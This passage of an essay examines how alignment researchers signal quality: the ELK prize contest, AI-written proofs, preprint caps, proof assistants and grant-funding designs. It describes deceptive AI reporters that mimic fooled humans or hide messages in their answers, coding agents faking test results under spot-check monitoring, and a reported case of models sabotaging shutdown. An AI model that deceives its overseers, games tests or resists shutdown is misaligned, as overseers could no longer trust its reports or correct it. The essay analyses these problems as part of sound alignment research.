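| A robber takes it behind a fake picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable training answers for cases like the first two, where both reporters are right, so both fit the training data equally well. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the simulator fits better than the translator because it copies the mistake. Entrants had to find a training strategy that would produce the translator anyway.

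### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy in ordinary language.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder explains how the desired reporter would work in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
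5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

In one round, the builder proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would now give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. It does perfectly in training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. The builder next proposes having AI systems help people learn more about the world.

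The breaker's world need only be possible, not likely. The failure must also be clear-cut, meaning the system understands the question and has the right information but still gives a plainly wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues left out most of the details, and compared this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it if necessary.

The game partly avoids the problem that Chan and colleagues saw with vague claims, which is that critics have to refute every reading of them. The breaker first looks for a counterexample that defeats a whole family of strategies, and the builder has to fill in details only if the breaker struggles to find one.

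Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), this game determined which proposals won money. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample listed so far, so that the judges needed a new one to defeat it. Entrants could submit a very vague idea if they also supplied a counterexample to the whole category. Otherwise, they had to be precise enough for the judges to understand how to carry out the proposal. An irrelevant theorem would not have helped an entry meet these requirements.

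### A proposal about sudden changes

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) credits Sam Marks with one of the winning ideas, which was to penalise a reporter for changing its answer when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a robber tries ten times to steal the diamond, each time putting up a screen that shows a film of the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. The video shows the screen going up on the first nine attempts but misses it on the tenth, when it goes up between two frames in about a five-hundredth of a second.

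The translator answers all ten times that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives the same answer nine times and then switches, because a person watching the tenth video would be fooled. If the developers add a one-point penalty each time the answer changes from one attempt to the next, the translator's total penalty is 0 and the simulator's is 1. Training that minimises the penalty would favour the translator.

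The developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. The judges' counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" hardly changes the text but reverses its meaning. Suppose a fake picture covers the camera in both cases. The translator then answers yes in one case and no in the other, and gets a penalty of 1. The simulator answers yes in both and gets a penalty of 0, so the same rule now favours the wrong reporter.

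An obvious revision is to make the predictor describe the world more smoothly, for instance by requiring its description to change gradually over time. The organisers doubted that such a description always exists, and pointed out that the world can also change abruptly. For example, a ball with slightly more momentum may roll over a hill instead of back down it, and end up somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The organisers had not found a version of the proposal that avoided these problems.

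Marks received $20,000 in the first round, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). The organisers could explain the flaw in this idea in a few paragraphs, but they still paid for it because it had required a new objection.

### Entries, awards and hours

The contest attracted 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average full prize was about $7,800, and 28 per cent of the proposals received money. The organisers had offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to them and either seemed promising enough or could be defeated only with another new idea, but they awarded no prize that large.

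Whether a proposal won a prize or only a mention depended on how much the judges had to assume to defeat it. The most common winning approach was to train a reporter whose answers would be useful to a second AI system, in the hope that honest answers would be the most useful. One counterexample is a reporter that encodes information in its choice of words. The judges thought such a code was essentially always possible, so proposals that it defeated earned only a mention. Other entrants blocked the code by removing everything but an answer's meaning and checking that answers were consistent. To defeat these proposals, the judges had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. That counterexample required a further assumption about the world, so the proposals won prizes.

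The organisers don't seem to have published how long the judging took. If two people had each spent an hour on every proposal, it would have taken 394 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. That is somewhat more than the estimate for Open Philanthropy's first review of MIRI, but it would have covered 197 proposals instead of five results. The organisers admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which they did not have time to correct. An earlier alignment prize had only 99 entries over four rounds, and *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* still lists the demands on the organisers' time as one of the prize's two main bottlenecks.

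Some entrants reported their hours in the discussion under Karnofsky's post. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the report on the problem, estimated that someone like her starting from the finished report would need about 20 hours for a 50 per cent chance of winning $5,000. If every proposal had taken 20 hours, entrants would have spent almost 4,000 hours in total and earned an average of about $70 an hour. Most would have earned nothing, but they would have spent only a few days, whereas a theorem can take months.

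The organisers were surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than they had expected. Of the 29 credits in their list of the main winning approaches, 16 are for making the reporter useful to another AI system. This may be because the problem has only a few natural approaches, or because people who have just read the same long report tend to think alike.

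### After the awards

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a retreat where the winners could meet each other and professional alignment researchers. The fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives the amount as $72,000 in the summary and $54,543 in the longer description, without explaining the difference. Asya Bergal, who evaluated the grant, considered the case straightforward because the winners were presumably more likely than most people to be able to contribute to alignment, and retreats had a good record of drawing people further into the field. A funder could now treat the prize, which had been awarded for an informal idea, as a credential without judging the idea again.

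There seems to be no public count of how many winners the centre hired or how many stayed in alignment research. One recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder, then disputed one of the organisers' published counterexamples. This person may well have been useful to the field even if their proposal failed.

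None of the winning ideas solved the problem. After the results, Mark Xu, one of the organisers, put the chance of a solution that works in every case at perhaps one in three. The Alignment Research Center's own research then became more mathematical. Its paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence" is about an open problem that the centre described as central to its approach. The centre had used informal arguments to discard ideas quickly, and used formal mathematics for a question it had decided was worth the effort.

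### What the contest could measure

In the same discussion, an employee of the centre said that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment was probably a good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours, including reading time. An experienced person who needed only two to eight hours was potentially a good researcher, the employee said, though people who took longer might be good too. Such a proposal is a signal like the ones in Spence's model, but it takes less effort than a theorem and is closer to the work the centre wanted done. It still doesn't show whether someone can choose a good problem, because the organisers had already chosen the problem.

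They had also decided what would count as a solution. In the rules, they doubted that better training data alone could work and held such proposals to a higher bar. A proposal that relied on future researchers to understand how a network works internally was easy to defeat, since the judges could imagine that those researchers never thought of anything clever. One reader objected that demanding a strategy that works for every possible predictor excluded the most promising approaches, which might work by restricting which predictors developers build.

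Christiano and colleagues insisted on the worst case partly because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems become more capable, leaving no time to find another. Simple imaginary cases are also much quicker to study than real networks. But a counterexample of this kind also needs a linking assumption. It shows that a strategy fails in some conceivable world, and a developer deciding whether to use the strategy has to ask whether real predictors resemble the imaginary one. The organisers were unsure whether their counterexample to a proposal for compressing the predictor's information was computationally feasible. They warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

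Judges can also misread an informal proposal. One entrant argued that the counterexample assigned to their proposal did not apply to it. The organiser who replied had misremembered the proposal. He accepted that he might have misunderstood it and asked for pseudocode or another precise description. Informality had made the proposal quick to write, but the two then argued at length about the details of what it meant. The organiser eventually suggested a different counterexample, which he had not fully worked out.

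Few people could have judged these entries. One entrant, a manager at a charity who took a week off work to compete, regretted that so few people could run such a contest and didn't know how to increase their number. A study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, concluded that a much larger alignment prize would need a question whose solution people could clearly recognise. Outsiders are unlikely to devote months to a prize if winning means only that five alignment researchers liked their proposal. The self-described junior generalist who wrote the study, in about 16 hours, therefore preferred problems closer to engineering, where it is easier to tell whether an answer works. This would exclude much of conceptual alignment research.

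## What a theorem signals when AI can write the proof

Lorell proved the natural latents conjecture with help from language models in 2026, a year after his and Wentworth's own proof failed. By the autumn of 2026, AI models were also settling much more famous questions.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades of small improvements many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps. The other hypothesis concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which the paper lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's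 model Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, simplified and strengthened it. Claude then checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

Ordinary grant applicants can use strong models too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and announces its release to ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

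The importance of the 3SUM result is also not clear from its statement. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than n². Specialists care because they had proved that a much faster algorithm for any of many other problems would also lower the exponent for 3SUM. They had taken this as evidence that those problems were hard too, and the new result removes that evidence. Alignment has no comparable list of statements that researchers agree are worth proving, so they would still have to argue about what to prove even with a model that can prove almost anything.

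### If everyone needs two weeks

In the earlier grant example, a theorem won a grant worth six months of work. Proving the theorem took an able researcher two months and a less able one eight, so only the able one applied. Now suppose that with an AI model, either of them can prove it in half a month. Each gains 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 months by applying, so both apply, and the grantmaker can no longer infer anything about a researcher's ability from the theorem. If the pool contains fifty able and fifty less able researchers, the grantmaker receives a hundred theorems instead of fifty. With money for fifty grants and no other information about the applicants, the grantmaker can expect to fund twenty-five able researchers instead of fifty.

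Asking for a harder theorem doesn't help if everyone still takes the same time to prove it. The theorem distinguishes the two researchers only when the able one's time, C, is more than 6/k and less than 6, where k is how many times as long the less able one takes. When k is 1, no value of C works, because it would have to be both above and below 6.

If AI instead made both researchers sixteen times as fast, the able one would need an eighth of a month and the less able one half a month. Both would still apply, but k would still be 4, and the grantmaker could restore the old signal by asking for sixteen times as much mathematics. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth in alignment research. People who can break a problem into lemmas may get more out of a model than people who can't, in which case some of the signal would survive.

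Faster proofs could also remove a bias toward tidy questions. An able prover who needed two months for a tidy question and ten for a messy one had good reason to choose the tidy one. If AI cuts both to two weeks, that reason disappears. But much of the ten months probably went into finding suitable definitions, and a model that only proves the statements it is given doesn't shorten that work.

### Fewer rewards or more papers

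Much depends on how quickly readers adjust. If grantmakers and reviewers stop treating a theorem as evidence of ability, authors have no reason to include one for show. Readers could also overreact and ignore careful mathematics, as Romer feared. Something similar is already happening to AI-written prose on LessWrong, where one reader reported mostly skipping sections that authors label as AI output.

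If readers adjust slowly, a theorem will bring the same reward as before for much less work, and authors will submit more of them. No one seems to have counted theorems, but the total number of papers has grown. The preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the later submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month across all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain people who were well above it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Boboris called the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

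arXiv's complaint is partly about quality. According to 闻乐 (2026), who covered the rule for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, arXiv objected to thin papers of narrow scope and to "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several. Submissions to its AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. In May, Cole (2026) had reported that arXiv would ban researchers for a year for submitting AI slop, and described the influx as "masquerading as rigorous science".

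The journal model of Tiokhin and colleagues helps explain how a cap can again deter authors from submitting weak papers, provided that moderators reject these more often than good ones. A rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, so an author with four papers ready has to hold back a good one to submit a weak one. An author with one paper a month gives up nothing, so the cap does little to make a single theorem more informative. The science blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits, so large collaborations can take turns. In October, the first month under the rule, arXiv received about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

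The cap could hold back good papers. Avasthi (2026) objected that arXiv is letting its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record each month, when people working with AI can now get from a question to a result in days.

Other gatekeepers have cut back. SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026) writes that the pause covered "theories about the future of AI" and was meant partly to relieve moderators. ICLR, the conference that published the Adam paper, culled submissions after what it called an influx of poorly written AI-generated work, and Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that scholars considered the process unfair. Appearances are likely to count in a hurried cull, since the people doing it have no time to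 read proofs.

One journal editor is trying to test whether authors understand their papers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers submitting AI-assisted papers they 'don't understand'* (2026) describes a system, still in development, that will question computer scientists about their own submissions. Authors who don't understand a proof would have to study it before answering, so the questions could restore a difference in effort between them and authors who do. The system would have to stop authors from passing the questions to a chatbot.

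### LessWrong's rules on AI writing

LessWrong has restricted AI-written text more directly. Its first rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, asked people not to submit unedited or lightly edited AI output, and a later note bars first-time writers from using any. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* introduced a requirement to put text that a language model wrote or heavily edited in a block labelled with the model's name. The site automatically rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores too high on its AI detector, even from established users.

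The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers should be able to ask an author why they are confident in a claim, and the answer is useless to them if it is that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. The same reasoning applies to a theorem whose author cannot explain why its premises are plausible.

However, the rules cover only the wording, not the mathematics. An argument that an author explains in their own words needs no label, even if a model helped develop it. One reader objected that they cared much more about where the arguments came from than about who chose the words. Another suggested asking whether the author could defend each claim without a language model. Some authors disclose AI help with the mathematics voluntarily. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from the MATS programme on how a person's present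 and future selves can work against each other, opens by stating that its mathematics relied on substantial AI assistance.

These rules affect newcomers most. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a newcomer to the site describes reading moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn what was unacceptable, and being surprised by how many they had rejected as suspected AI writing. One moderator, giving a personal view, would trust AI-assisted writing mainly from people who had written several posts with at least 100 karma, or obviously could. If other readers think the same way, easily produced proofs will make an author's reputation matter more and make it harder for beginners to get noticed by proving something.

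### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. It would have rejected the faulty proof in the Adam paper and the false lemma that misled Wentworth and Lorell. It could also have done one MIRI reviewer's search for gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence", leaving the reviewer more time to ask what the theorem meant. But Lean would have accepted Turner's power-seeking theorems along with the assumption he later regretted, that an agent's goal is its reward.

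Somebody also has to translate the informal claim into Lean. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that no sound automatic check can tell whether a translation is faithful. Even experts make mistakes, including on problems whose meaning nobody disputes. In ProofNet, a collection of translated undergraduate problems, 118 of the 371 translations were wrong. In PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition, people have found at least 58 errors in 672 translations.

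A program can check a new translation by trying to prove it equivalent to a trusted one. This check is more reliable if the reasoning the program may use is limited, because any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, and without limits the program could match "1 + 1 = 2" with Fermat's Last Theorem. When one such limited checker reports a match, it is right 98 per cent of the time, but it finds only 48 per cent of genuine matches. It can also wrongly match n × 1 = n with n + 0 = n, because both are so easy to prove. The method needs a trusted translation to start from, which a new concept like agency doesn't have. Min and colleagues note that when a field has no formal library, most of the work is building one, and that current methods don't attempt to produce the basic definitions.

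A small slip in a definition can make a theorem worthless without making it false. Suppose a researcher wants to measure an agent's regret, the best possible score minus the agent's own, but reverses the subtraction. In ordinary arithmetic, an agent that scores 2 out of a possible 10 would get −8, and somebody would notice. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and every agent gets a regret of zero. Lean will certify this as a theorem.

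A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its definitions. Suppose a paper calls a system "shutdown-safe" if it obeys every command to switch off and every command to stay on. The paper's model also lets two users give opposite commands at once, so no system can meet this definition. "Every shutdown-safe system is harmless" is then true because there are no counterexamples, but "every shutdown-safe system is harmful" is true for the same reason, and Lean would accept a proof of either. A reader would find the problem quickly by asking for an example of a shutdown-safe system, but a grantmaker who knew only that a computer had verified the theorem would miss it.

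### Can models judge the research?

If AI could also judge which questions matter, grantmakers would have less need for signals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

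Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, there is little sign in the results that this kind of judgement improves with other abilities.

Some of the models' mistakes came from rewarding the wrong feature. Each proposal answered a motivating question, but both the researchers and the models were told not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the models' justifications were based on how well each had answered it. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A funder who used such a model to screen applications might favour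 those that closely echoed its call for proposals.

The human researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before discussion, counting judgments at every level of confidence. If a funder relied on one of them to choose between two proposals, a second would reverse the choice almost half the time. They spent about six minutes on each proposal and another four on discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed more reasoning, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The test covers only experimental proposals, so it doesn't measure how well anyone judges a theorem's relevance.

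*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with human papers published in 2026 in four areas of computing, including machine learning systems and automated research. Experts who did not know which were which found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. If the same is true in alignment, a reader who judges a proposal by its polish is relying on the quality that AI imitates best.

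Expert opinion is an uncertain standard, because people often change their minds about an idea after somebody has tried it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses recorded outcomes instead. It takes points in long tasks where AI agents had a choice between two directions, and asks models to predict which direction did better. Training for better judgement also made agents more successful at their tasks. Doing the same for conceptual alignment research would require many past choices whose results are already known.

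## Funding practices that could weaken the pressure

AI models can't yet reliably pick the more useful of two safety proposals, and human experts often disagree, so funders will keep relying partly on signals of quality. They can still reduce or increase how much an applicant gains by looking rigorous, by changing how they choose between applications or what they pay for. The evidence on such changes comes mainly from funding lotteries in other fields, an economic model and a comparison of biologists, and almost none of it comes from alignment research. Current funders' published criteria show what they ask for, but not how well those criteria work.

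### What funders ask of theorists now

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 areas of technical safety research and a budget of roughly $40 million. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving. Theorists could apply to study why trained models generalise well or badly. But Open Philanthropy set a "high bar" for conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and it encouraged applicants who had a choice to pick other areas. It said the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew.

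The UK AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project with a coalition of other funders. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that first-stage assessors considered whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable" (having clear, tangible outputs), and whether the team was likely to deliver. None of these five criteria covers what a theorem would show about real systems, though an assessor could raise this under relevance.

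Some funders exclude purely conceptual work. In a call for proposals on the safety of multi-agent AI systems, the Cooperative AI Foundation ruled out conceptual or philosophical contributions that had neither technical elements nor a plausible path to use. This is a reasonable way to avoid vague proposals, but it also gives philosophers with good arguments a reason to add formal results to them.

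### Short applications and interviews

Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a form of no more than 300 words, which leaves little room for formal mathematics, and then invited promising applicants to send a fuller plan. For small grants, it expected to decide after a short video call. The UK AI Security Institute first asked for a 500-word problem statement and short sections on deliverables and budget. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the result. The sponsors' help should reduce the advantage of applicants who are good at writing proposals.

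Shorter forms do not always save work. When an Australian medical research funder halved the length of its main application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it than before (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019, *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*). The grants were just as valuable, so applicants kept competing for them within the shorter form. Applicants to a German programme spent about six hours on a statement of at most 1,500 characters, and their collaborators spent almost five more (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). A full proposal took the two groups 72 hours in total.

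The interview probably does more than the word limit to discourage unnecessary formalism. A grantmaker can ask what would happen to a theorem if one of its premises were false, and an applicant who included the theorem for show may struggle to answer. But applicants can rehearse, and a fluent speaker may make a weak answer sound good. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a comparison of its impressions from these calls with the projects' results.

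Funders could have evaluators write down their scores before an interview call and explain any change afterwards. Research on review panels suggests this precaution, although interviews are not panel discussions. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' scores from before it.

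### A statement of what each theorem supports

A funder could also require applicants to say which claim each theorem supports and what assumptions link the two. This could directly reduce the reward for spurious theorems, because applicants would have to write down the connection that a busy reviewer might otherwise take for granted.

Suppose a researcher asks for $60,000 to study spot checks on AI coding agents, which sometimes fake test results to make broken code look finished. In the proposal's model, an agent gains g points when a fake goes unnoticed, loses L points when an inspector catches it, and gets 0 for an honest result. The inspector examines a randomly chosen share, p, of the results and catches every fake among them. The expected value of faking is then:

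(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is negative when p is greater than g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, the inspector has to examine more than 10 per cent of the results.

| Question | Applicant's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the proposal claim? | Occasional inspections can stop AI coding agents from faking test results. |
| What does the theorem prove? | An agent that maximises its expected score will not fake results if p > g/(g + L). |
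| Which linking assumptions does the claim need? | Real agents behave as if they were maximising this score. They cannot predict inspections. Inspectors catch every fake they examine. |
| Which assumption is the weakest, and what if it fails? | Inspectors may miss fakes. If they catch only half, they must examine more than 20 per cent of results. If they catch fewer than one in ten, even examining everything is not enough. |
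| How could someone test it? | Plant 100 fakes and count how many the inspectors find. |
| What else would change if the theorem were false? | The recommended inspection rate, but not the experiment with planted fakes. |

A reviewer who reads the fourth row can see that the project should begin by measuring how good inspectors are. Without the statement, the applicant might have spent the year extending the theorem to agents with more complicated scores.

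No alignment funder seems to require such a statement of assumptions, so we have no direct evidence that it works. Applicants could list safe assumptions and omit the doubtful one, or have a language model write something plausible. A reviewer can make this harder by identifying one missing assumption and asking about it in the interview. The requirement should also apply to proposals without theorems, because applicants could otherwise avoid it by keeping their arguments vague.

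Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Position*, which examines studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a particular setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a harmful effect in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, which requires researchers to intervene and test other explanations. For example, one study reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Other researchers then found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. The first study's behavioural evidence was not enough to establish self-preservation, which is a claim about causes.

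The paper includes a checklist for authors, who should state the kind of evidence behind each headline claim, list two to five other explanations, and say what their definition excludes and what their evidence doesn't establish. Measurement details matter too. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model responses with different automated judges and cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

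Gupta and colleagues anticipate the complaint that high standards could delay action on serious risks. They answer that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring or further study, as long as authors don't present it as proof of a model's motives. A funder could likewise support a theorem as exploratory work when its linking assumptions are doubtful. Gupta and colleagues document the problems but do not test whether researchers who use the checklist make fewer exaggerated claims.

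### Separate scores for relevance and technique

In its review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked its advisors to judge a result's importance for safety separately from its difficulty. A funder that does this also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one proposal gets 9 out of 10 for technique and 3 for relevance, and another gets 5 and 6. Adding the scores favours the first by 12 to 11, but requiring at least 5 for relevance rules it out and leaves only the second.

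The funder should choose the rule for combining criteria into an overall judgement before reading any applications. Wang cites research showing that panels give the criteria uneven, unstated weights. A panel impressed by a proof, for example, might give relevance less weight when judging that application.

Admiration for a proof's technique could also raise its relevance score. To prevent this, one group could score relevance from the plain-language claim and the linking assumptions, without seeing the proof, while specialists score the technique. Applicants would then have more reason to exaggerate relevance, so the group scoring it would need to judge how plausible the assumptions are, as well as how much the claim would matter if true.

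### Drawing lots among sound proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove unsound proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Adding a second theorem to a proposal that would already pass review therefore does not improve its chance of funding.

Gross and Bergstrom's model shows what else a lottery might save. Each researcher has an idea of value v and chooses how strong a proposal, x, to write. Stronger proposals take more time away from research, but a researcher with a better idea can write a strong one more cheaply. If the chance of winning is η(x), the cost of writing is c(v, x), and the researcher recovers a share k of that cost because writing sharpens the idea, the researcher chooses x to maximise:

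v × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, the winners all write equally strong proposals, just strong enough that competing isn't worthwhile for people with weaker ideas. When the funder makes fewer grants, the people who just miss out have better ideas, so the winners have to work harder to stay ahead of them.

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with ideas worth between 0.25 and 1, with low values more common. They set the cost to x²/v and k to one-third. The figures below follow from these assumptions if reviewers make no mistakes.

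| Per grant | Competition funding 45% | Competition funding 15% | Lottery in which 45% qualify and 15% win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the research | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On average, the lottery funds less valuable ideas than the 15 per cent competition, but it saves enough time to produce a larger net gain. In the model, a lottery's net gain per grant depends on how many people qualify, not how many win. Prestige makes competitions more wasteful, because applicants who want a grant for their careers put in extra effort without changing who wins.

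Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numbers on data, and their model leaves out the effort of reviewing proposals. The model also assumes that a strong proposal is easier to write when the idea is good. If an irrelevant theorem or an AI system can make a weak idea look strong, that assumption fails, and the competition loses some of its advantage in finding good ideas.

Wang's study, from September 2026, gives a reason not to use lotteries too widely. Wang compared ways of choosing papers for extra places from 10,625 that ICLR had rejected. With enough places to increase the number of accepted papers by 10 per cent, choosing by the reviewers' average score found better-cited papers than a lottery did. It also beat a rule that favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points, and that rule did about as well as the lottery. The result gives little support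 to the practice, used by some funders, of letting a single reviewer rescue a proposal, although a real reviewer with only one such vote might use it with more care than this rule reflects.

The average score was informative, so a funder shouldn't ignore it. But Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including weak ones, whereas most funders' lotteries first exclude weak proposals. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a theorem is relevant to AI safety, and Wang could verify them for only about 70 per cent of the eligible papers.

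The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of risky research. The fund removes applicants' names for the first screening, has a jury judge which proposals deserve funding, and makes the final choice partly by lot. Vingre's evaluation in *Funding high-risk research* found that awards depended less on past citations than in the conventional programme, and that citations of the funded work varied more. About a quarter of the winners said they had not achieved their original aims, but most had no difficulty publishing. The evaluation doesn't seem to separate the lottery's effect from that of anonymous screening or openly accepting failure.

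The German programme that Luebber and colleagues studied drew lots before any expert review. It funded new ideas in university teaching, not research. In 2024 it received 6,033 short statements, randomly selected 500 applicants to write full proposals, and funded 152 of them. From reported working hours, Luebber and colleagues estimated that the process cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to write a full proposal had done so. Applicants were almost evenly split on which system they preferred overall, but only 35 per cent considered the lottery fairer.

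Drawing names by lottery before reading any applications would be risky for conceptual alignment research. If only five of a hundred applicants had a really important idea, drawing twenty names would exclude four of those five on average.

In older trials, funders drew lots after reviewing proposals. The British Academy began doing so for its small research grants in 2022. The change attracted about 500 more applicants a year, according to Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*. The Volkswagen Foundation took proposals that had passed review and chose some by jury and others by lot. Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), in *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, report no difference between the two groups in standard measures such as publications and patent applications. This suggests that the jury's finer distinctions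 added little, at least on these measures, which may not reflect the importance of the work.

Applicants can game a lottery by entering several times, or by having colleagues submit versions of the same idea. AI makes this easy, so a funder would need to limit entries per team and reject near-copies. A lottery among all proposals above a threshold may also fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. A funder can avoid this by funding the clear winners first and drawing only among proposals that reviewers cannot rank against each other.

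When alignment grants are awarded by lottery, the threshold for entry matters most. If reviewers admit only proposals that look technically impressive, applicants will still add theorems to get in.

### Longer grants to people

The best-known evidence for funding people instead of projects is a 2011 paper by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute supported its investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction, and gave those it did not renew two years to wind down. The US National Institutes of Health typically made shorter grants for more specific projects. The economists compared the Howard Hughes investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, as Slate explains.

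Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. The appointees also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. This is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and its committees may have recognised promise that did not show in a publication record. Its support was also generous as well as long. Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true. It also notes that the institute funds a narrow elite and that Azoulay was unsure how far the model could expand. Biologists can expect experimental results within five years, but an alignment theorist may still not know by then whether a definition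 was useful.

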